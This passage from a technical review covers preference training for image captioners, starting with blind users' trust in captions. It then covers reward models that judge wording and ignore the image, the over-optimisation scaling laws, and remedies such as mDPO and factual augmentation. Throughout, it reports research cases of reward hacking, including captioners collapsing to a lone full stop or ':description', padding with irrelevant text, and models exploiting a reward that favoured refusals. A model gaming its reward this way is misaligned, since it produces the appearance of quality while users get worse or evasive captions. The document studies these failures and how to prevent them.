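Participants mostly believed the captions anyway. One explained, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference". When a caption didn't fit the text of the tweet, participants tended to invent a story that joined the two. One tweet from Hillary Clinton urged readers to prove wrong those who say that "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. Another participant supposed that the skateboarder must be an older man, which would fit the message, and said she would probably have retweeted it. She had put her trust in the captions at only 50% and said she normally checked pictures with her daughter first.

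The six did not agree on how much risk to accept. One preferred less information if it was reliable. Another, even after learning how wrong some captions had been, preferred more information that might be false, and wanted to decide for himself whether to believe it. A fixed weight on precision will not suit both, whether a designer sets it or a reward model learns it from raters.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 100 blind and visually impaired people heard ten tweets with captions. Some heard the software's confidence stated positively ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others heard it stated negatively ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Overall trust was fairly high, at 3.9 out of 5, and did not differ with the wording. But when a caption fitted its tweet badly, trust in it was lower with the negative wording than with the positive (1.8 versus 2.0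 on a three-point scale), and so were ratings of how much it helped people understand the image (3.4 versus 3.8 out of 5). For captions that fitted well, the negative wording raised the helpfulness rating slightly, from 3.8 to 4.0.

These effects are small, and they depend on the software detecting when it is likely to be wrong. It often failed to do so, and in one case it gave a 98% chance that a photograph of an alligator crossing a golf course showed a horse in a green field. Captioners have improved a lot since then, so errors are rarer, but readers are probably also less suspicious of the ones that remain.

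Wording that stressed the chance of error made blind readers a little more sceptical of the captions that deserved it. But in Hosking and colleagues' text experiment, raters gave the lowest quality scores to the cautious answers. If caption raters share this preference, a reward model trained on their choices would train a captioner to drop the phrases that warn blind readers about possible errors.

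## Reward models that score the text and ignore the image

Raters see the image when they compare two captions. The reward model also receives the image, but its training does not ensure that it uses it. If the wording of the captions is enough to predict which one a rater chose, the model can predict the choices just as well from the text alone. A captioner trained on that model's scores then learns to produce the wording raters prefer, regardless of what the image shows.

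### Why the preference loss allows it

Suppose a reward model's score has a part $t(y)$ that depends on the caption alone, and a part $g(x, y)$ that depends on how well the caption fits the photograph. The score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss is then

$$\underbrace{t(y_w) - t(y_l)}_{\text{wording}} \;+\; \underbrace{g(x, y_w) - g(x, y_l)}_{\text{fit to the photograph}}$$

The loss falls as this sum grows, no matter which part causes the increase. The model cannot lower the loss by scoring the image alone, because any such score cancels out.

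Once the reward model can separate a pair by wording, the pair also contributes little to further training. Its gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.5 for a pair the model can't separate. If wording alone supplies a margin of 3, it falls to 0.047, about a tenth as much, even if the rejected caption contains a false claim that had no effect on its score.

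Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Devil Is in the Details* that a reward model usually won't learn to check the image first, though in principle it could, because a photograph holds a mass of shapes, textures and background detail, while a telltale phrase is easy to pick up. They tested this by letting reward models see each image in more and finer pieces. Accuracy stayed the same on familiar kinds of data and mostly rose on unfamiliar data, but not by much.

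*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) demonstrates this more directly with a reinforcement learning experiment. The researchers trained a vision-language model on a task whose answers were in the images. In one version, they also put a caption of each training image in the prompt, so the model could read the answer there. That model earned nearly all the available reward for accuracy. But when tested on images alone, it improved by only 0.120 on the main measure, compared with 0.323 for a model trained without the captions.

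### Accuracy with the images removed

Li and colleagues trained reward models on three existing preference sets, which mix image captioning with questions about images. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V (an OpenAI model) judged four answers to each of about 79,000 requests. POVID has about 16,000 requests, each with a standard answer and a worse version with hallucinations added. RLHF-V has about 5,000 requests, and people produced its better answers by correcting a model's errors.

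Each reward model was InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that gives a single score. The researchers froze the image encoder and trained the rest. They tested each model on held-out pairs from all three sets. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
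|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy is 91.4% on familiar data (the diagonal) and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The model trained on POVID ranks every POVID pair correctly but scores slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this drop. Training on only 3,000 VLFeedback requests gave an average accuracy of 78.8% on the other two sets, compared with 79.3% for all 79,000.

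The researchers next removed the images from training, from testing, or from both, and measured accuracy on familiar data again.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |

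The bottom row shows that wording predicts nearly all the labels that the full model gets right. The second row shows that a model trained with images also relies mostly on wording and uses the images only a little, since it loses just 2.8 points without them.

Li and colleagues found that the text-only models did poorly on unfamiliar data, so most of what they had learned was specific to one dataset. Legitimate knowledge that a model might learn from text alone, such as which claims are implausible in any photograph, should carry over to other datasets.

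To measure how far the full models depend on such patterns, the researchers defined *Shortcut-Failure Degradation*. It takes three steps:

1. Train a text-only copy of the reward model from the same starting weights and on the same pairs.
2. Divide an unfamiliar test set into the pairs that the text-only copy ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly.
3. Subtract the full model's accuracy on the incorrect group from its accuracy on the correct group.

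A model that judged captions by the image should do about equally well on both groups. Across the six unfamiliar combinations, the difference in accuracy ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. If, for example, the text-only copy ranked 60% of the pairs in a test set correctly and the full model ranked 68% correctly, a difference of 39.5 points would mean that the full model was right on about 84% of the pairs where the wording favours the correct choice and 44% of the pairs where it misleads.

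Some of the difference probably has other causes. A mislabelled pair will count against both models, and some pairs are hard, so even a model that uses the image is unlikely to get a result of exactly zero. Mislabelled and hard pairs would have to be very common to explain an average of 39.5 points.

### Length and other clues in the wording

Length is the obvious possible explanation. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and only 31.5% of POVID's. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore be about 68% accurate on RLHF-V, and always choosing the shorter one would be about as accurate on POVID (ignoring ties). These opposite length preferences may also contribute to the POVID model's failure on RLHF-V.

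The text-only models score 85.5% on RLHF-V and 99.5% on POVID, far more than answer length alone could explain. When Li and colleagues removed examples from each test set until preferred and rejected answers were equal in length, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly.

POVID's preference data can also teach a model to penalise extra description. Its rejected answers are good answers with errors added, and the process that adds the errors often adds descriptive details that the question did not ask for. In an invented example that follows the pattern the researchers describe, the question is what colour a bus is, the preferred answer is "The bus is red", and the rejected answer is "The bus is blue, and several people are waiting beside it". The pair is meant to teach the model that the bus isn't blue, but the model can pick the right answer without using the image, by rejecting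 the one with extra description.

The researchers checked this by slightly rewording a similar pair. Both the full model and the text-only model then failed to score the correct answer higher. Such a rule would be particularly harmful for a captioner, since people want extra description in a detailed caption.

Training a reward model to prefer human captions can cause a similar problem. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a small scoring layer on a frozen vision-language model to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The layer scored 36% on a general test of reward models, below chance. When used to choose among several captions of an image, it consistently picked more hallucinated ones. The human and model captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the layer apparently learned the wrong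 differences. COCO-HF, the ranked set of Zhang and colleagues, also mixes human and model captions, so a reward model trained on it could learn to recognise the author too.

Developers can try to remove known shortcuts one by one. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, stock phrases and markers of confidence among the shortcuts that researchers have found in text-only reward models, and notes that many remedies only cover features someone has specified in advance. Those remedies would miss a feature such as "mentions people beside the bus", which nobody would have thought to specify.

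### More weight for pairs that wording cannot solve

Li and colleagues' remedy needs no list, because a text-only model finds the clues itself. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with the images and one without. For each pair, let $L$ be the loss of the full copy and $L_t$ the loss of the text-only copy. The full copy's loss on that pair is then multiplied by

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

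The weight $w$ is treated as a constant during the update, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the weight. The text-only copy is discarded after training, and the remaining model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

When the full copy still scores both captions in a pair equally, $L = 0.69$. If the text-only copy ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 3, then $L_t = 0.049$ and the weight is 0.07. If the text-only copy ranks the pair incorrectly by a margin of 1, then $L_t = 1.31$ and the weight is 0.65, more than nine times as much. If the full copy later ranks that misranked pair correctly by a margin of 1, presumably with the help of the image, the weight rises to 0.81.

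Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. A small loss on familiar data is expected when a model stops using some clues specific to its training set. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of InternVL2 also improved on unfamiliar data, by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points with 4 billion.

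The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and had GPT-4o grade the choices. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness with images, InternVL2-8B scored 73.3 without selection. Selection by the ordinary POVID reward model lowered this to 69.6, while the reweighted version raised it only slightly, to 73.8. The reward models trained on RLHF-V did better, with 73.1 for the ordinary version and 79.6 for the reweighted one.

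Reweighting leaves several problems unsolved. It can only emphasise pairs already in the training set, and a text-only model solves 99.5% of POVID's test pairs, which leaves very few that require the image. A text-only model often can't predict the label of a mislabelled pair, so that pair may keep a substantial weight. Reweighting also changes how the reward model predicts labels without correcting the labels themselves. If raters preferred a caption with an invented kettle because they missed the error, even a reward model that uses the image well will learn to reward such errors.

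*DA-DPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimisation. It finds that training on image-and-text preferences overfits to the easy pairs, so it uses existing vision-language models to estimate each pair's difficulty and gives the harder ones more weight. The method works only as well as those models judge the pairs.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

Another approach is to build pairs whose wording doesn't reveal which caption is correct. Li, Fan and colleagues start from a real caption and change one detail, for example turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The author, style and number of words stay the same, so a model has to use the colour of the fence in the image to choose correctly. The edits are simple text substitutions, so a computer can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

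Taking the wrong caption from another photograph takes just as little effort but works badly. A scoring layer trained only on such pairs got 99% of them right, yet did worse on the general test than the underlying model did with no training. The pairs are too easy because the layer can get them right by matching topics, and a caption that wrongly describes a fence as blue still has the right topic. The layer also learned a preference based on length and style.

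The single-fact edits also leave some clues in the text itself. About a third of the altered captions in Li, Fan and colleagues' collection are some 5% shorter than the originals, and the trained layers learned to use length, in opposite directions for a small and a larger model. Substitutions can presumably also produce odd combinations, such as a green horse, that a reader could reject without seeing the picture.

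Reward models for image generators have the opposite fault, favouring how an image looks over whether it matches the prompt. They usually learn from two images made for one prompt, and the image that matches better often looks better too. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined HPSv3, a reward model built by training the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on more than a million preference pairs. This training raised its accuracy at predicting human choices from 56.6% to 66.8%, but lowered its accuracy on Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in different arrangements, from 83.4% to 66.9%. They then added pairs with one image and two prompts, one right and one wrong, and a reward model trained on the mixture improved on both kinds of test.

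A reward model learns from whatever differs within a pair, so it can't use a shortcut whose source is the same on both sides. A caption reward model trains on two captions of the same image, and clues in the text can reveal which caption was preferred without the model using the image.

### Text preferences as a first stage

Preferences about text can still be useful to a model that scores captions. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *RoVRM*, start from the shortage of preference data with images, and train a reward model in three stages:

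1. It learns from about 20,000 preference pairs that involve only text.
2. It learns from 10,000 pairs about images, with a written caption in place of each image.
3. It learns from about 83,000 pairs with the images themselves.

The researchers choose the pairs for the first two stages by estimating which ones would transfer best to the next stage.

The finished model, RoVRM, selected the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open vision-language model. Without selection, 37.1% of descriptions on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, contained a hallucination. Selection reduced this to 29.0% with a reward model trained only on the image pairs, and to 23.9% with RoVRM. RoVRM's selections also covered slightly more of the objects in the images, so the reduction did not come merely from leaving things out.

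A reward model trained only on text preferences gave worse results, especially in reinforcement learning. So text preferences seem to help as preparation for training on images, but not as a substitute for it. These tests measure the answers that RoVRM selects, not how much its scores would change if the images were removed. An image-removal test like Li and colleagues' would measure that change.

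### The same fault in direct preference optimisation

The DPO loss has the same form, so it allows the same shortcut. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the captioner's preference between two captions in the way that the reward was split earlier. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability of a caption when the captioner receives the request without the image. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} + \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}\right]$$

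The first term on the right is the preference from wording alone, and the bracketed term is what the image adds. DPO can lower its loss by raising either one.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found signs that preference training can ignore the images. They trained Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The version trained without images did about as well, and possibly slightly better, on MMHalBench, a test of hallucination in answers about images. The test has only 96 questions, so the result rules out a large benefit from the images but not a small one.

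Their method, mDPO, adds a second kind of pair, with one caption and two images. The preferred image is the original $x$, and the rejected image $x'$ is a small random crop that has lost most of the information. With $s_\theta$ as the implicit reward of DPO, the added loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{image}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x', y_w)\big)\right]$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same caption, so its wording gives neither side an advantage. The captioner can lower this loss only by making the caption more probable with the full image than with the crop.

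mDPO also adds an "anchor", a third loss that keeps the preferred caption at least as probable as it was before training. Ordinary DPO can widen the gap between two captions while making both less probable, which wastes good examples.

| Model | Descriptions naming an absent object, Object HalBench | Descriptions with a hallucination, AMBER | Objects covered, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
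| with DPO | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the image pairs. Removing them raised Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 40.3%, while removing the anchor raised it to 34.3%. Using an unrelated image instead of the crop as the rejected image raised the rate to 40.7%, probably because an unrelated image is too easy to reject. The researchers call the loss of coverage minor. That is fair for LLaVA, but the share of objects Bunny covered fell from about three-quarters to about two-thirds, so some of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects.

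Feng and colleagues studied which image to use as the rejected one. They compared LLaVA's internal representations of 200 images with those of copies from which they had removed the key content. The two groups largely overlapped both before and after DPO, so DPO seems to have left an existing weakness in place rather than created it. Their method makes 30 copies of an image, each with a random 9% masked, and keeps the one least similar to the original according to CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore. This copy is usually missing something important. Together with several other changes to the loss, the method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 4.3%. Its coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 46.7%, which the researchers attribute to more cautious captions that leave out uncertain claims.

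*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) identifies two flaws in training on image pairs. First, the loss omits the term $\beta \log \big(Z(x)/Z(x')\big)$. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels in ordinary DPO, but with two images the constants $Z(x)$ and $Z(x')$ differ and do not cancel. Second, some methods introduce a new shortcut by generating the rejected image from a text description. That image differs from the original in style and background, so a model can reject it without checking the detail in question.

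They address the first flaw by showing the model both images together and telling it to answer about the first or the second. The two captions then share one input, and the constants cancel again. Each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so it is preferred in one comparison and rejected in the other. If wording alone raises one caption's score above the other's by a margin $m$, the two losses add up to $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$, which is lowest when $m = 0$, so a preference based on wording can only raise the loss.

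To address the second flaw, they edit one detail of the original image and change the caption as little as possible to match. The edited images are much closer to the originals than generated images are, with an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 compared with 72.9.

The gains are modest. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks, which mostly test perception and hallucination through questions rather than captions.

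| Training method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated images | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited images | LLaVA-OneVision, generated images | LLaVA-OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 61.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

Better pairs helped plain DPO more than mDPO's change to the loss did for LLaVA-OneVision, but they made almost no difference for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, where changing the loss helped more. With both models, the new method also did worse than plain DPO on AMBER's questions about relations between objects. Only 828 of the 19,453 edited examples changed a relation, so the models were trained on few cases where a caption put the right objects in the wrong arrangement.

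## What happens when a captioner is trained against a learned reward

In most tests, a reward model only has to rank existing captions. During training, the captioner keeps writing new ones, and any type of caption that the reward model overrates tends to become more common. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where it helps, so that the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

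### Why the reward outruns quality

Write $X$ for a caption's true quality and $Z$ for the reward model's error, so that the score is $S = X + Z$. A caption with a very high score is usually good, but the error is usually in its favour too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of a high score is real when $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed:

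$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[S]\big)$$

If quality and error have equal variance, a caption that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the same caption is only half a point better. Quality still rises whenever the score does, but by less.

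Caption quality can fall if the reward model's errors grow as the captioner's outputs move away from the captions in the preference data. Suppose the rated captions have at most 15 words, and each word within that range adds 0.1 points of quality. The reward model learns to give 0.1 points per word. Beyond 15 words, the additional words are padding and guesses, and each lowers quality by 0.05 points. At 15 words, score and quality are both 1.5. At 40 words, the score is 4.0 and the quality is 0.25. The preference data can't correct this error because it contains no captions longer than 15 words.

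Gao and colleagues think errors of this type explain most of the drops in quality in their experiments. They also use length as their example, and say they have seen optimised language models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

An imperfect reward doesn't have to make captions worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. Such a reward still ranks outputs correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The risk depends on whether the reward model overrates captions that training can easily reach. Long captions are easy to reach, since the captioner only has to keep generating text.

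### The rise and fall of quality

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports the pattern in human ratings of summaries of online posts. The researchers trained several summarisers against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and raters compared the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually raters liked the summaries with higher reward-model scores less.

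That project's later reward models were good at detecting some factual errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the largest model they tested scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It also favoured longer summaries. When an edit meant to improve a summary also shortened it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

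Human comparisons are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, then optimised language models against the proxies. They did this by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score $R$ follows these formulas closely:

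$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. With either method, quality rises from $R = 0$ at the starting model, peaks and then falls back to zero, so a run that goes on for much too long can lose everything it gained. With best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$, where $R = \gamma d$, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

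Larger reward models and more data both improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quality at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty's effect was like stopping early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, adds $\gamma d \log k$ to the gold score. With a single round, the gold score peaks at $R = \gamma d$. Using three rounds to cover that distance would slightly more than double the gain, since $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

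These experiments leave out mistakes by human raters, because the gold model's preferences count as the truth.

### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

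Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. With 10,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 9.2. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 11.5, which increases the achievable gain by only 12%. The theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, which is clearly too pessimistic for captions. But the formula also fitted experiments with real language models and up to 300,000 comparisons, explaining at least 97% of the variation.

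Over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

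In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but around step 240 Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

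Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias can't explain this, because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount would raise the whole curve, not make it climb while the other falls. The stronger judge's own errors could have changed during training, so the researchers also examined the answers and found that they had become more like templates. Dropping about half of the criteria, chosen at random at each step, reduced the damage. Late in training, the average science score was 57.4% with this method and 50.4% without it. Both are well below the ordinary run's peak of 67.5%, so stopping at the right moment would have helped more.

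Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar divergence in vision-language models that had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward checked only the form of the output and favoured refusals. After training with this reward, a model with 2 billion parameters exploited it in 42.6% of outputs, as judged by a much larger model. The share was 18.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters, but 54.9% of that model's outputs were still worse than before this training. These rewards were fixed rules, so the experiment provides evidence about optimisation with images but little about rewards learned from people.

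CIDEr can produce the same pattern in a captioner. *READ More than What You See* (2026) trains a model to write audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. Longer training kept raising CIDEr while the descriptions became less distinctive and less accurate about actions. The researchers suspect that the model was increasingly using common words and generic phrases, which are more likely to match a reference.

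### A full stop scored above 0.9

Sharma and colleagues faced an extreme form of the problem in 2019. They had human ratings only for captions written by earlier models, but policy-gradient training requires a reward for any caption the captioner samples. So they trained a rating estimator to predict the average human rating from the image and the caption. On unseen captions from the Caption-Quality dataset, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.52 with the actual average ratings.

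They then trained a captioner on the estimated ratings, together with the usual imitation loss on reference captions. New raters saw no improvement. When they gave the reward a weight of 100, which made the imitation loss nearly irrelevant, the captioner produced the same caption for every image. The estimator gave scores above 0.9 to these captions, such as an empty string or a lone full stop.

The estimator was trained on the output of working captioning models, whose captions don't normally consist of a single full stop. It had no training signal for such a caption, so the score it gave one was arbitrary. That score happened to be high, so training made the captioner more likely to produce full stops. If the average estimate is 0.66, a full stop that scores 0.9 has an advantage of 0.24, whatever the image contains. Once the captioner writes nothing else, every sample gets the average reward,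 so the advantage is zero and the reward no longer pushes the captioner towards anything better.

The remedy was to stop estimating. In their second method, Sharma and colleagues drew captions from the rated dataset instead of from the captioner and used the real ratings as rewards. The update is the policy gradient with one extra factor:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

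Here $q$ is the distribution that supplies the captions, and the fraction corrects for the different rate at which the captioner would have sampled them. The baseline $b$ is the average rating in the dataset. A caption without a rating gets the reward $b$, so it has no effect.

The table shows how the methods did on 1,000 new images. The first column of figures is the share of new raters' answers to the Caption-Quality question that were yes. For the other columns, three raters compared each caption with one from the imitation-only captioner. They gave 1 point for "much better" and 0.5 for "slightly better", and deducted the same points when the caption was worse. These columns show the average as a percentage.

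| Training | Rated good | Informativeness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.2% | | | |
| Imitation, plus model captions with ratings above a threshold of 0.5 | 66.7% | +1.78% | +0.18% | +0.10% |
| Estimated ratings as reward | 66.0% | −0.33% | −0.35% | +0.08% |
| Real ratings as reward | 68.4% | +7.45% | +5.90% | +1.69% |

The gains from real ratings are clear but modest. An average of +5.90% for correctness would result if the new caption were slightly better in 12% of comparisons and equal in the rest. Several of the improvements came from dropping details that can't be confirmed from the image. For example, the imitation-only captioner described "runners in the half marathon", and the retrained one wrote "person running in a race".

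The Caption-Quality raters had only said whether each caption was good. Since training on their answers made captions more correct, those answers must have carried some information about accuracy. The estimator learned from the same answers, but the captioner trained against it became no more correct, so the information was apparently lost between the ratings and the reward. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the estimator used so much memory that the researchers had to train with smaller batches. But the estimator scored a full stop at 0.9, which suggests that it was the main problem.

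Low ratings seem to have mattered a great deal, since adding only the well-rated captions as examples to imitate had little effect. Existing models already tended to write similar captions.

The disadvantage of using real ratings is that the captioner gets feedback only on captions that someone has already rated, most of which contain the mistakes of older models. If the captioner starts making new mistakes, the dataset won't include them.

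### Captions that shrink and captions that swell

Larger and newer reward models haven't ended these collapses. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the same captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, against two judges. The first was UnifiedReward, a general reward model for images and text. The captions got shorter until the captioner wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many captions from text-to-image datasets. Those captions tend to be short and mention only the main objects.

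The second judge was another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prompted to rate captions. It rated long ones higher, and the captioner learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave the captions to a language model that couldn't see the images and had it answer questions about the images. Its average score over 11 benchmarks was 39.9 with captions from the original captioner, 38.4 after training with UnifiedReward and 42.5 after training with Qwen as the judge. The UnifiedReward score presumably comes from before the final collapse, since a caption like ":description" wouldn't provide the answers to many chart questions. The score improved with Qwen despite the irrelevant passages, probably because this test, like Tang and colleagues' question-based reward, doesn't directly penalize text that is irrelevant to the questions.

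### LLaVA-RLHF and a reward model that reads captions

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that is harder to spot than full stops or ":description". After training, the model's answers improved on a general test but not on a test of hallucination. The model, LLaVA-RLHF, first appeared in 2023 and answers many kinds of questions about images, including requests to describe them. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

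Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers. They were told to choose the answer that hallucinated less, and to consider helpfulness only when neither hallucinated. On held-out pairs, the reward model agreed with the workers' choices 65% of the time, close to the 69% rate at which workers agreed with one another.

In early experiments, however, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the answers that reinforcement learning produced. Sun and colleagues had initialised it from a version of the model they were training, and they think it inherited that model's weakness in relating text to images. This would make it hard for the reward model to penalise mistakes that both models were prone to.

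Their remedy, which they call factual augmentation, is to give the reward model true text about the image. For photographs from MSCOCO, it receives the five human captions along with the image and the answer. For one set of multiple-choice questions, it receives written explanations of the correct answer instead. It gets this text both when training on the comparisons and when scoring new answers. In the researchers' example, the model describes a sign as "American Fast Food", but the human captions give the text as "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food". The reward model can therefore detect the error by comparing the two texts, without having to read the blurred sign.

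Sun and colleagues also added two simple rules. For questions with a known answer, a correct response earns 2 extra points and a wrong one earns none. The other rule is a length penalty, equal to the number of tokens divided by 896 and multiplied by 10 for general questions or 40 for detailed descriptions. At 40, a hundred extra tokens lower the reward by about 4.5 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the reward model would have to assign a 99% probability to a rater preferring the longer description to offset that penalty.

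The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version. LLaVA-Bench tests general helpfulness, and MMHalBench, which Sun and colleagues created for this work, tests hallucination. GPT-4 grades both, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
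| RLHF with true text and the two rules | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

With the larger reward model, ordinary RLHF raised the general score by 7 points but did not change the hallucination score, even though raters had been told to put honesty first. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Instructions to raters affect only the labels, and the reward model still has to learn from those labels to check an answer against the image.

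The full method improved both scores, but we can't tell which part caused the improvement, because the experiment introduced the true text and the two rules together. The gain from 1.8 to 2.1 also calls for caution, because Sun and colleagues admit that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHalBench, and a length penalty encourages short answers. Nor did the share of answers containing a hallucination fall. It was 67% before RLHF and 68% after it for the 7B model, and 55% and 57% for the 13B model. Evasion alone should have lowered this share, because an evasive answer contains little that could be false. More probably, the answers became more informative or their errors less serious.

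The gain in general helpfulness is also uneven. Most of it came from complex reasoning questions, where the 7B model's score rose from 95.0 to 109.5. On detailed descriptions it rose from 74.6 to 79.0. For the reasoning questions, the length coefficient had the opposite sign and gave longer answers a small bonus. The researchers note that automated graders may favour long answers too. However, three human evaluators also preferred the RLHF answers overall when they compared them without knowing which model had written them. RLHF won 35 comparisons and lost 20 for the 7B model, and won 49 and lost 11 for the 13B model, with the rest tied.

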